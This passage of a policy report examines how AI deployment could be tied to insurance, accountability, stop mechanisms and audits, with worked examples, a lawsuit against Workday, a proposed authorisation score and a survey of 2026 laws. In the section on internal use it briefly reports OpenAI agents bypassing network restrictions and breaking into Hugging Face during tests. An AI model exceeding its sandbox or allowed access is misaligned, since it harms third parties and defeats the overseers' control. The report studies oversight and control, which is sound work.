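| Industry pool | Each developer has a reason to watch the others | A few members may all fail together, or keep out a new competitor |
| Risk-priced state insurance | The developer pays something for harms no insurer will cover | Officials must set a price that nobody can check against claims |
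| Refusing deployment | Nobody is exposed to a loss that can't be paid | People lose the system's benefits, perhaps only because insurers lack data |

Trout accepts a cap on liability if it is high enough, because he expects developers to do little more for safety once damages exceed a certain level. That isn't always true, since raising the cover from $20 billion to $30 billion in the earlier example changed whether the safeguard was worth buying.

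Insurers could raise the cap by selling catastrophe bonds, which Tomei and colleagues suggest for AI. Investors receive interest but lose their money if a disaster defined in the bond happens. This would bring in capital from outside the insurance industry. However, a disaster can ruin policyholders without meeting the definition that triggers the bond.

Trout prefers the pool to be a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses, because members share expertise and put pressure on careless members. If developers wouldn't form one, he would have the government force insurers to cover them jointly, at higher premiums. Either arrangement would preserve more of the market test than a subsidy, since private money would still be at risk. However, a mutual of four or five AI companies would have few outsiders to question an assumption that all its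 members shared.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory state insurance for harms that no private policy covers. Experts, including the insured developers, would estimate the risk, and each developer would pay a fee based on that estimate. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honesty by giving higher scores to answers that are more common than respondents predicted. The fees would help pay for safety research.

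For a possible loss of $1 trillion, an estimated yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 gives a fee of $100 million, and an estimate of 1 in 1,000 gives $1 billion. The two nuclear estimates differed by a factor of 50, so a tenfold disagreement is plausible. Developers would also gain by colluding to give low estimates. The fee is in effect a tax on danger, and it can be useful even if the amount is somewhat wrong, as long as it falls when a developer removes a danger.

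For losses that money can repair, the most promising arrangement is for private insurers to cover the first part and an industry pool to cover losses above that, with any public money used last and charged for. For losses that money can't repair, a regulator has to refuse deployment until there is strong evidence that the harm won't happen.

### Insurers as regulators

Compulsory insurance would let insurers decide which AI systems people may use. CSIS, which favours a larger role for insurance, accepts that this is somewhat uncomfortable, because voters can't remove insurers, and insurers don't have to consider any public interest beyond their own losses.

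Insurers can be too cautious because they pay for the harm an AI system causes but don't gain from the harm it prevents. Suppose an AI service that advises callers with chest pain would prevent 50 deaths a year and cause one. The insurer would pay for the one death and gain nothing from the 50 lives saved. Where insurance is mandatory, the service closes if the charity that runs it can't afford the premium.

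Insurers can also be too lax, because they have no reason to prevent harm that nobody can sue over. Trout acknowledges that his approach works poorly for harms that are widely spread or have no clear cause. He gives the decline of American newsrooms as an example, since online advertising, changing business models and social media algorithms all contributed and no court could assign the blame.

The single insurer that Trout favours would have a further conflict of interest if developers were liable only for negligence. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could limit its claims by keeping that standard low, and might oppose research that would raise it. Trout therefore recommends strict liability, under which meeting a weak industry standard is no defence.

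Defenders reply that legislatures are often too slow to do the job themselves. American cybersecurity law covered only a few sectors for decades, while insurers could change their terms at each renewal. Trout also cites a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s, which found that the insurance lobby had surprisingly little influence.

A regulator could use insurers' expertise without giving them the final decision, as governments do in fire safety. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts model safety codes. These codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them, so elected officials can change or reject them. An AI regulator could likewise adopt insurers' safety standards only after public review, and decide itself which harms a policy must cover. It would also need the power to exempt a service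 like the one for callers with chest pain, and a budget to compensate the victims if the exemption proved to be a mistake.

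## Who answers for harm, and how to test that they do

An insurer can pay for a harm without anyone having to explain it. If a hospital's triage software misses a patient's stroke, the insurer may settle the claim, and the patient may never learn who chose the software, whether anyone warned against it, or whether the hospital has changed anything since.

Most research on accountability for AI starts from a definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens published in 2007. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) breaks it into parts. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever is entitled to demand the explanation, such as a court, a regulator or the public.

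| Part | In the hospital | If this part is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An identified party | The medical director who approved the software | Everyone took part and nobody decided |
| A duty to explain | She must give her reasons and evidence | The patient knows whom to blame but not why it happened |
| Someone entitled to demand the explanation | The patient, a health inspector or a court | The explanation stays inside the hospital |
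| A possible consequence | The inspector can suspend the software, or a court can award damages | She explains, and nothing changes |

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards by which the forum judges the actor. Without agreed standards, the director can explain her decision at length and nobody can tell whether it was good enough. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that anyone harmed by blameworthy conduct is almost always entitled to an explanation. In practice, the patient has to find out that software was involved before she can ask for one.

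Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. A company can be liable without being accountable, for instance if it settles a claim on confidential terms. The reverse can happen when an official loses a post over a decision that cost nobody any money. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) distinguishes both from responsibility, which covers obligations defined in advance.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that record-keeping supports accountability, but record-keeping can't replace it. A hospital could keep perfect, tamper-evident logs that no outsider has a right to see. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "the name is decoration" if a record can change nothing.

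### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, the ability to monitor and stop a system, from institutional control. An organisation has institutional control if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to make a difference. Those people must also answer for failing to act. If a hospital's AI system has a working off switch but no employee has the authority to use it, the hospital has only technical control.

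They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI to answer three questions in public.

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for approving it?
2. Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it?

A company's answer must name who owns the decision, give a date and a measurable number, and describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the company may say so instead. "A senior committee reviews every launch" meets none of these four requirements. A hypothetical answer that meets all four would be: "Since 1 March, Maria Lind can halt any of our customer-facing agents. She has reviewed 40 launches and changed six after objections. In an observed drill on 12 May, she halted an agent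 in four minutes."

For the second question, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a supervisor inside each frontier developer with the authority to stop actions on a short, published list. These might include starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A pooled fund would finance the supervisor, who would not report to the chief executive and whom the developer could not dismiss. As of October 2026, the researchers had found no developer that had described who outside the company could stop any of its actions.

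A contract could create this authority without a new law, but a developer facing a costly stop might withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision will need legislation. But a supervisor may not use all the powers the law gives it. The Swiss financial supervisor used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

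Agents need named owners too, because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved to another job. The paper proposes a register that gives each agent an owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. In a 2026 survey it cites, 82 percent of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is only a rough guide.

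### Fifty older mechanisms

To show that these ideas are not new, Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty rules, offices, tools and sayings from other fields and matched each to their questions.

| What the mechanism addresses | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who inside can say no | 14 | Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord that stops it |
| Who outside checks | 13 | A jury of goldsmiths tests the Royal Mint's coins |
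| Whether checking keeps pace | 10 | Stock exchanges halt trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance |
| All three | 8 | A football referee |
| Why answers must be public | 5 | Politicians register who pays them |

They conclude that almost every mechanism began as one rule, which one party adopted without waiting for others. This supports their proposal that a single developer start by publishing its answers. But their table doesn't record how each mechanism began, and some entries don't fit this pattern. The missile inspections of 1987 required a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and an international committee of banking supervisors agreed on the capital rules in the table.

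The authors also chose the examples to illustrate principles they already held, and they say the list is not evidence that such arrangements would work for AI. Testing whether small beginnings succeed would require a sample that also included those that came to nothing. The list is more useful as a collection of designs, including failures such as letting Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX.

### Two clocks and a growing backlog

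For the third question, each developer would publish two durations for every new generation of model. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope was fixed in advance.

Suppose a developer has a new generation ready every four months, and the only qualified team needs six months for each review.

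| Generation | Ready | Review finished | Wait | Newest generation by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months | 2 |
| 2 | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 months | 4 |
| 3 | Month 8 | Month 18 | 10 months | 5 |
| 4 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months | 7 |

The wait grows by two months with each generation. After two years, three generations still lack a finished review, and the team's newest findings concern a model three generations behind the current one. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of unfinished checking "review debt".

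A second team would stop the backlog from growing, because two teams can complete four reviews a year and the developer produces three generations. But the published durations would still be four months to produce a generation and six to review it, with or without the second team, so a regulator should also ask how many generations remain unreviewed. Even with two teams, a model released as soon as it was ready would be in use for six months before its review was finished.

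Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that developers publish a rule for what they must finish before taking the next step. If the rule were that no model could go on sale until its review was complete, the developer with one team could release a generation only every six months. A company that was the only one to adopt this rule might fall behind its competitors, so they ask developers only to publish their rules at first. Binding rules would come in a later contract that takes effect once enough developers have signed.

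Developers could make the clocks look better by starting the first one late or narrowing the review, so the supervisor would keep both clocks and the raw timestamps. Neither duration measures safety, because the length of a review doesn't determine whether it finds the main problem.

### From the developer to the injured person

Even when we know who made a decision, we may not know who will pay for the harm. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a software company, which builds it into the triage tool and sells the tool to the hospital. After the missed stroke, a court orders the hospital to pay the patient $2 million. The hospital will try to recover the money from the software company, but standard contracts limit how much it can get.

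Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company's liability to a customer is generally capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent. The same cap applies to the customer's liability. The terms also exclude indirect losses, and they leave the customer to judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. Anthropic promises to cover third-party claims against a customer only if they concern intellectual property.

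The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also requires customers to cover third-party claims against OpenAI over applications the customers have built. The cap does not apply to this obligation, so a small software company could owe far more than it paid for the model.

Suppose the hospital pays the software company $50,000 a year, the software company pays the developer $200,000 a year, and both contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. Even if the model was at fault and the exclusion of indirect losses doesn't apply, the $2 million divides as follows.

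| Party | Pays | Recovers | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | $1,950,000 |
| Software company | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Developer | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

The hospital bears 97.5 percent of the loss. The patient signed neither contract, so the caps would not normally limit a direct claim against the developer. But the patient would have to prove how a distant company caused the injury. If the patient won, terms like OpenAI's could require the software company to reimburse the developer.

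Caps of this kind seem to be common. Mack reports in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that 88 percent of AI vendors in a sample of contracts cap their own liability, while 38 percent cap the customer's. The figures for online software in general are 81 and 44 percent, so AI contracts are only somewhat more one-sided. The two differ more on legal compliance, with 17 percent of the AI contracts committing the vendor to obey all applicable laws, compared with 36 percent for online software.

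Mack doesn't give the size of the caps. The data came from TermScout, a contract-rating company whose *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* puts the usual cap for online software at 12 months of fees. These figures suggest that deployers bear most of the remaining losses under their contracts, but the figures don't show who paid after actual harms.

Vendors have a reasonable case for some limit on their liability. A company that earns $50,000 from a hospital can't guarantee the care of every patient, and the hospital decides how its staff use the tool. This argument is much weaker for a fault inside the model that no hospital could have found. A regulator could allow liability caps in general but forbid them for such faults.

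### Mobley v. Workday

A California case shows how hard it can be to find someone who must answer for harm. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection within an hour. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023.

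Workday argued that the discrimination laws did not cover it as a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge reasoned that, without the agency theory, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

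That ruling identified a party who might have to answer, but getting an explanation has been harder. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to go ahead as a nationwide group action. A year later, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the judge ruled that lawyer-client privilege protected the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

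The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that customers own that data under Workday's contract. Yet some of the organisations the applicants had demanded data from told them to ask Workday.

Law360's case timeline, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that the judge let the claims under California law proceed in June 2026 and refused Workday an early appeal in July. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that she also struck out a new theory that Workday was a direct employer.

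Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in the latest filings, dated 10 November, Workday asked the judge to refuse class status for the wider claims and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Workday argues that employers made the decisions, and that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained contained no ages. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

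The court protected the bias tests from disclosure partly because Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Requiring vendors to submit such tests before deployment might therefore make it easier for injured people to obtain them. Without such a rule, vendors have a reason to withhold the tests, and Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run them under their lawyers' direction so that the results stay privileged.

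### Measuring accountability

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions a company recorded and how many were challenged, changed as a result, or stopped. Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could gain if companies adopted these measures. A regulator could turn the counts into proportions and add two measures of what happens to injured people.

| Measure | How it can mislead | Possible check |
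|---|---|---|
| Share of consequential decisions with a named owner | The company decides which decisions count | Search software release records for decisions missing from the list |
| Share of challenged decisions that changed | Managers can invite easy objections | Read the objections and interview critics in confidence |
| Time from harm to compensation | The average omits people who received nothing | Include open and abandoned claims |
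| Share of harms for which a solvent defendant exists | A huge harm counts the same as a small one | Weight each harm by its cost |

Suppose a bank lists 200 consequential decisions about its AI systems and names an owner for 190 of them, or 95 percent. An auditor then searches the bank's release records and finds another 100 that the bank did not list. The share with a named owner is therefore 190 out of 300, or 63 percent. Owners also need real authority, so the auditor could ask a few of them to explain a decision without preparation and to halt the system in a drill.

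If colleagues challenged 60 of the bank's decisions and 12 of those changed, the share is 20 percent. No share is ideal, since zero suggests that nobody listens and a very high share may mean that managers propose careless plans. Rosenbacke et al. still consider changed decisions more informative than stops, because a changed decision shows that an objection worked before an emergency.

Compensation times need the most care. Suppose ten people file claims. Four are paid after one, two, two and three years, and the other six are still waiting after five years. The company can truthfully report that paid claims took two years on average, but that figure leaves out the six people who have waited longest.

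Assessing whether a solvent defendant exists means listing plausible harms and asking who would be liable for each and whether they could pay. Suppose 98 harms cost $50,000 each and two cost $100 million each, and a different deployer with $10 million is liable for each harm.

Share of harms paid in full = 98 / 100 = 98%

Share of costs paid = ($4.9 million + $20 million) / $204.9 million ≈ 12%

The regulator needs both figures, because firms too small to pay for the harm they can do barely affect the first one. The calculation also assumes that every victim can prove who was at fault, but the Workday case shows that some may not be able to.

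### Owners and scapegoats

Critics of named ownership worry that it will create scapegoats. A hospital could name a junior doctor who approves 300 triage decisions a shift, then blame that doctor when one is wrong, while the managers who set the workload and the company that trained the model escape attention. Naming one person also fits poorly with the account of accountability in a review by Wieringa, which *Computer Says No* (2021) draws on. Wieringa described accountability for algorithms as "a networked account", in which several parties must explain what they did at different stages of a system's life.

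Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that naming an owner is meant to keep responsibility for decisions from getting lost in committees, not to blame one person for an institution's failure. The owner must be senior, and the record must show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said. If the system causes serious harm, reviewers judge the decision by what people knew at the time. A reasonable decision is defensible even if it turned out badly, but ignoring a warning without giving a written reason is not.

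This reply works only if reviewers can set aside what happened later. People who know that a patient died may find the warning signs more obvious than they were. A regulator could test for this by giving two groups of reviewers the same mix of decisions, some that ended well and some that ended badly, telling only one group the outcomes, and comparing their verdicts.

Even a fair review may lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that too much personal exposure has this effect, as when a surgeon keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They also accept that a complex failure won't always trace back to one decision or person.

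An auditor could test whether a company is using its named owners as scapegoats by examining every review that followed a serious harm. The auditor would count how often these reviews led to changes in budgets, staffing or senior management, and how often only the named owner faced consequences. If those who face consequences usually had no power to refuse, the company has named the wrong owners.

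## Combining the properties into one deployment decision

A named owner can explain what an AI system did only if someone kept reliable records. The British Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted hundreds of people who ran Post Office branches. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that logging may count as a critical function, citing the difficulty of proving that Horizon had failed. Accountability therefore depends partly on auditability, and the other properties also depend on one another.

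### Shared evidence

An insurer needs audit evidence to tell careful clients from careless ones, and it needs a working stop mechanism to limit its losses. The payment agent described earlier sends $60,000 to a fraudster in the three minutes it takes to stop it. If nobody could stop it until the end of an eight-hour day, it could send $9.6 million, and the company would need 160 times as much cover. Audits also depend on the other properties. An auditor can't test the stop mechanism without authority to interrupt the system, and a bad audit report changes nothing unless somebody has to respond to it.

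Because the properties share evidence, the assessments can all be wrong at once. Suppose each of four assessments has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system. If the errors were independent, all four would be wrong in 1 case out of 10,000. But suppose all four rely on the agent's own log, the log is false in 5 percent of cases, and a false log always results in a wrong pass. All four would then be wrong in at least 5 percent of cases, which is at least 500 times as often as with independent errors. This is another reason to require records that the agent's own software did not write.

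A system can also do well on one property and still cause harm that another property should have prevented.

| What the company can show | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The stop works in every drill | A reckless owner ignores real alarms because stopping would lose sales |
| The system has $50 million of insurance | The policy excludes bodily injury, the worst harm the system could cause |
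| Independent records cover every action | The records show exactly how the agent emptied an account, but nobody could stop it |
| A named director answers for the system | The company has $10 million and the harm costs $100 million |

The reckless owner is the hardest of these to detect, because a drill tests whether people can stop the system, not whether they would. An assessor could trigger a realistic false alarm at a busy time, without telling the managers it is a test, and see whether they stop the system despite the disruption.

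### Averaging or requiring every pass

Suppose an assessor scores a system from 0 to 1 on each property, with a pass mark of 0.7. The system gets 0.9 each for auditability, insurability and accountability, but 0.3 for controllability.

Average = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.75, which passes

Lowest score = 0.3, which fails

In the average, good records can make up for a stop that seldom works. Giving controllability double weight lowers the average to 0.66, so this system would fail. But a system with an equally bad stop and perfect scores on everything else would pass with 0.72. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises low scores more heavily. The original system would fail with 0.68, but raising its controllability score to just 0.35 would be enough to pass.

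Requiring every property to pass avoids this problem but creates others. With a pass mark of 0.7, a system that scores 0.95 on three properties and 0.69 on the fourth fails, while a system that scores 0.7 on all four passes. The rule also rejects more sound systems by mistake. If each test passes a sound system 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, only 66 percent of sound systems pass all four. Collecting more evidence on each property reduces these mistakes. Letting companies retake a test until they pass would reduce them too, but would also let more unsafe systems through.

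Requiring a system to pass on auditability, controllability and insurability separately seems right when a failure could cause serious harm, because good records cannot undo a death. An average score across the three may be good enough for low-stakes software, such as a tool for booking meeting rooms.

### The AI Deployment Authorisation Score

Saparning proposed the AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS) in January 2026. It is probably the most direct attempt to turn such properties into a single decision. Its stated goal is AI that can operate only where it is auditable, controllable, insurable and legally accountable. The inputs are a description of the system and its intended use, the country where it will run, and evidence such as attack-test findings and monitoring plans. An assessor uses these to calculate five scores from 0 to 100, each with a confidence interval. Saparning also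 matches each score to requirements in EU law.

| Score | What it measures | Matching EU requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (R) | Probability and severity of harm | Risk management and accuracy |
| Alignment (A) | How far behaviour fits human goals, professional norms and regulations | Lawful intended purpose |
| Externality (E) | Size of the effects on third parties, such as discrimination or lost jobs | Anti-discrimination and fundamental rights |
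| Control (C) | Reliability of human override, shutdown and other interventions | Human oversight |
| Auditability (T) | Completeness and integrity of logs and data records | Data governance and record-keeping |

Insurability and accountability have no separate scores. Saparning expects insurers to refuse cover to uncertified systems, and courts to treat a certificate as evidence that the deployer took reasonable care. But a system could be certified even if its owner had no insurance and no money to pay victims.

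For high-risk uses, the default rule is

APPROVED if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ, otherwise DENIED

τ stands for the thresholds, which depend on the country and the use. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each confidence interval must also be above its threshold. Suppose the control score were the percentage of drills in which a stop worked, and the threshold were 95. A system that succeeded in all 29 of its drills would score 100, but the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval would be only about 90, so it would fail. It would need 59 successes in 59 drills to pass.

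Regulators could instead use a weighted average for low-risk administrative systems, or put control and auditability ahead of everything else for national security systems. They could also approve a system with conditions, such as extra logging or a human veto.

The formula has two mistakes. Risk and externality measure harm, yet a system passes only if they are high enough, so a dangerous system would be more likely to pass than a safe one. Reversing those two scales would fix this. The formula also compares the lowest of the five scores with every threshold. If the thresholds were 90 for control and 60 for alignment, a system scoring 95 and 65 would meet both but still fail, because its lowest score, 65, is below 90. Saparning's text makes clear that each score should be compared only with its own threshold.

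More seriously, the paper gives no numerical thresholds, no method for turning evidence into scores, no worked example and no test on a real system. Nobody knows whether two assessors with the same evidence would reach the same decision. Researchers could run a simple trial by giving ten assessors identical files on 20 systems and counting how often they agree.

Saparning also says that hashes will expose fake audits, but, as with logs, a hash can't show that a report was true when the auditor signed it. The paper warns that companies will try to game certification, but it also describes the score as a "strategic moat" that would bring in "economic rents". Whoever ran the system would therefore have a reason to make certificates indispensable, whether or not the certificates predicted safety.

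### Deciding whether the payment agent may run

Suppose the company with the payment agent applies for permission to deploy it under a rule that requires a pass on every property. The application first defines the scope of use. The agent may pay invoices of up to $5,000 from suppliers already on the company's list, but may not add suppliers or change their bank details. The application also names the model version, the tools, the monitor and the staff on duty, because the tests will cover only that combination.

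An outside assessor then collects the evidence, including records directly from the bank. If a required item is missing, the assessor doesn't guess a score. As in Saparning's scheme, missing evidence leads to refusal or human review. The regulator has already fixed the thresholds, so neither the company nor the assessor can adjust them after seeing the results.

| Property | Threshold | Hypothetical result | Verdict |
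|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | The agent's log disagrees with the bank's records on fewer than 1 in 1,000 payments | No disagreements in 3,000 randomly chosen payments | Pass |
| Controllability | The company cancels every planted payment before it becomes final in at least 95 percent of drills | 59 successes in 59 drills, some at night | Pass |
| Insurability | Cover for wrongful payments is at least as large as the most the agent could lose in a day | $1 million of cover for a possible loss of $9.6 million | Fail |
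| Accountability | A named executive can stop the agent, and the company can pay the deductible | The finance director stopped it in a drill, and the company has the cash | Pass |

The insurance threshold uses a whole day's payments because 59 clean drills still leave up to a 5 percent chance that the stop fails. If the stop failed, the company might notice the fraud only when it checked its accounts in the evening.

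A regulator couldn't examine every payment agent in the country, so an accredited assessor might decide cases of this size and leave larger ones to the regulator. One named person should sign the decision and record any objections. A common fund, not the applicant, should pay the assessor.

Here the assessor can approve the agent with a limit. If the bank refuses any payment that would take the day's total above $1 million, the largest daily loss equals the insurance cover, and the agent passes. It can then make about 2,000 payments a day instead of 19,200, and the company has to handle the rest another way or buy more insurance.

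The bank's daily limit is the kind of safeguard Bloomfield and Rushby favour. They think it is infeasible to understand AI components almost completely, so they would trust those components as little as possible and surround them with simpler "guards" that engineers can check by conventional methods. The limit works whatever the model does, as long as the agent can't change it.

After a few months without a mistake, the company will probably ask for a higher limit. But Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about even. If engineers are already 95 percent confident that a conventional system has no dangerous faults, the same record can justify relying on it for about 10*n* more hours. Operators can then start with a few copies and add more as they gain experience. This may not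 work for AI components, because engineers don't understand them well enough to justify the initial confidence. The assessor could still allow $2 million a day once the company has $2 million of cover, since that decision doesn't depend on the agent becoming more reliable.

The permission expires after four months. A new model version, a new tool, a failed drill or a large wrongful payment would reopen the decision sooner. Some events that don't change the software would too, such as the finance director leaving or the insurer adding an AI exclusion at renewal.

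The company also needs a plan for losing its permission. In Saparning's scheme, a system loses its authorisation automatically when a score falls below its threshold. That is sensible if the agent may be paying a fraudster, and the bank should then revoke its credential immediately. But if a document has merely expired, suddenly stopping all payments could hurt suppliers, so the permission could allow a few days for clerks to take over.

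Some duties must continue after the agent stops. The company must keep the logs, the finance director must still answer questions, and the insurance must still pay for past mistakes. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, so the company may have to buy an extension.

### What the law requires in December 2026

No American or European law makes deployment depend on all four properties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

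Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The value of these audits will depend on their depth, since at AAL-1, the lowest AI Assurance Level, an auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

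*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ most in who tests the models and what a developer needs before release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also included incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

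| Law or proposal | Auditability | Controllability | Accountability | Can it block deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Published framework, but no compulsory outside audit | No required test of a stop | Incident reports and whistleblower protection | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published framework, but no compulsory outside audit | No required test of a stop | Incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | No |
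| SB 315, Illinois | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No required test of a stop | Similar to the other two states | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs and technical documentation | Human oversight, including a way to halt the system | Duties for providers and deployers, with fines | Yes, if a system breaks the rules, but the main duties start in December 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Independent verification organisations | Only as far as the evaluations test it | A new regulator and incident reports | Yes, for dangerous models |
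| MONITOR Act, proposed | Independent verification organisations | Only as far as the evaluations test it | A new regulator | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, proposed | Government evaluators inside companies | The regulator could require a set level of human oversight | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

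None of the seven appears to require insurance, so a developer could meet every requirement and still be unable to pay for a disaster, even under the SAFE AI Act's strict approach to liability.

Of the laws already passed, the EU's comes closest to setting a condition for deployment. Saparning objects that the law's assessments rely on documents and happen only from time to time, so a system could drift out of compliance between them. Most providers will also assess their own systems.

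Another American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, concentrates on control. Introduced in July, it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Including throttling is useful because a company may slow down a system that it would hesitate to switch off. But a regulator would still need drills to show that the developer can stop the system fast enough.

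For now, the federal government exerts much of its influence without legislation. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Commerce Department has also used export controls on Anthropic's model Fable. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticises this approach as ad hoc and lacking due process, and says it may have a weak legal basis.

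On 3 December, Trump's AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines fall sooner than any of the bills could take effect. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the underlying accord as nonbinding, so a company could miss a deadline without breaking the law.

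### Internal use and downloadable models

A rule that applies only at public release would not have covered the most serious AI incident of the summer, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in internal training and security tests. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for more examination of models before internal and public deployment.

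Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also called for the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The delay shows that a developer can wait voluntarily, but it doesn't show that competitors would do the same.

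SB 53 partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to send California summaries of their own assessments of its catastrophic risks. A law that required approval for internal use would also have to define when that use begins. If it began when ordinary employees could use the model, a company could first run thousands of agents and call it testing. A better trigger might be the first time a model can act outside an isolated test environment. OpenAI's agents bypassed their network restrictions, so an outsider would have to test the isolation too.

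A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them. Suppose 100,000 organisations run their own copies of a model with a dangerous fault. If 90 percent install a correction, 10,000 will still be running the faulty version. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once.

A hospital can still log, limit and insure its own copy, so conditions on deployers can work for downloaded models. Those conditions do little to stop criminals, who won't apply for permission. The decision to publish weights therefore needs stricter evidence than a decision about a hosted service, including tests of what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy would in effect ban publishing weights. That would stop some dangerous releases, but also deprive researchers and small companies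 of models they can inspect and run themselves.

### Who sets the thresholds

Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks and so largely choose their own thresholds. They know their systems best, but strict limits also burden them. ARI and its allies want the government, not AI companies, to set binding standards. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, agrees. "No industry gets to police itself," she said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

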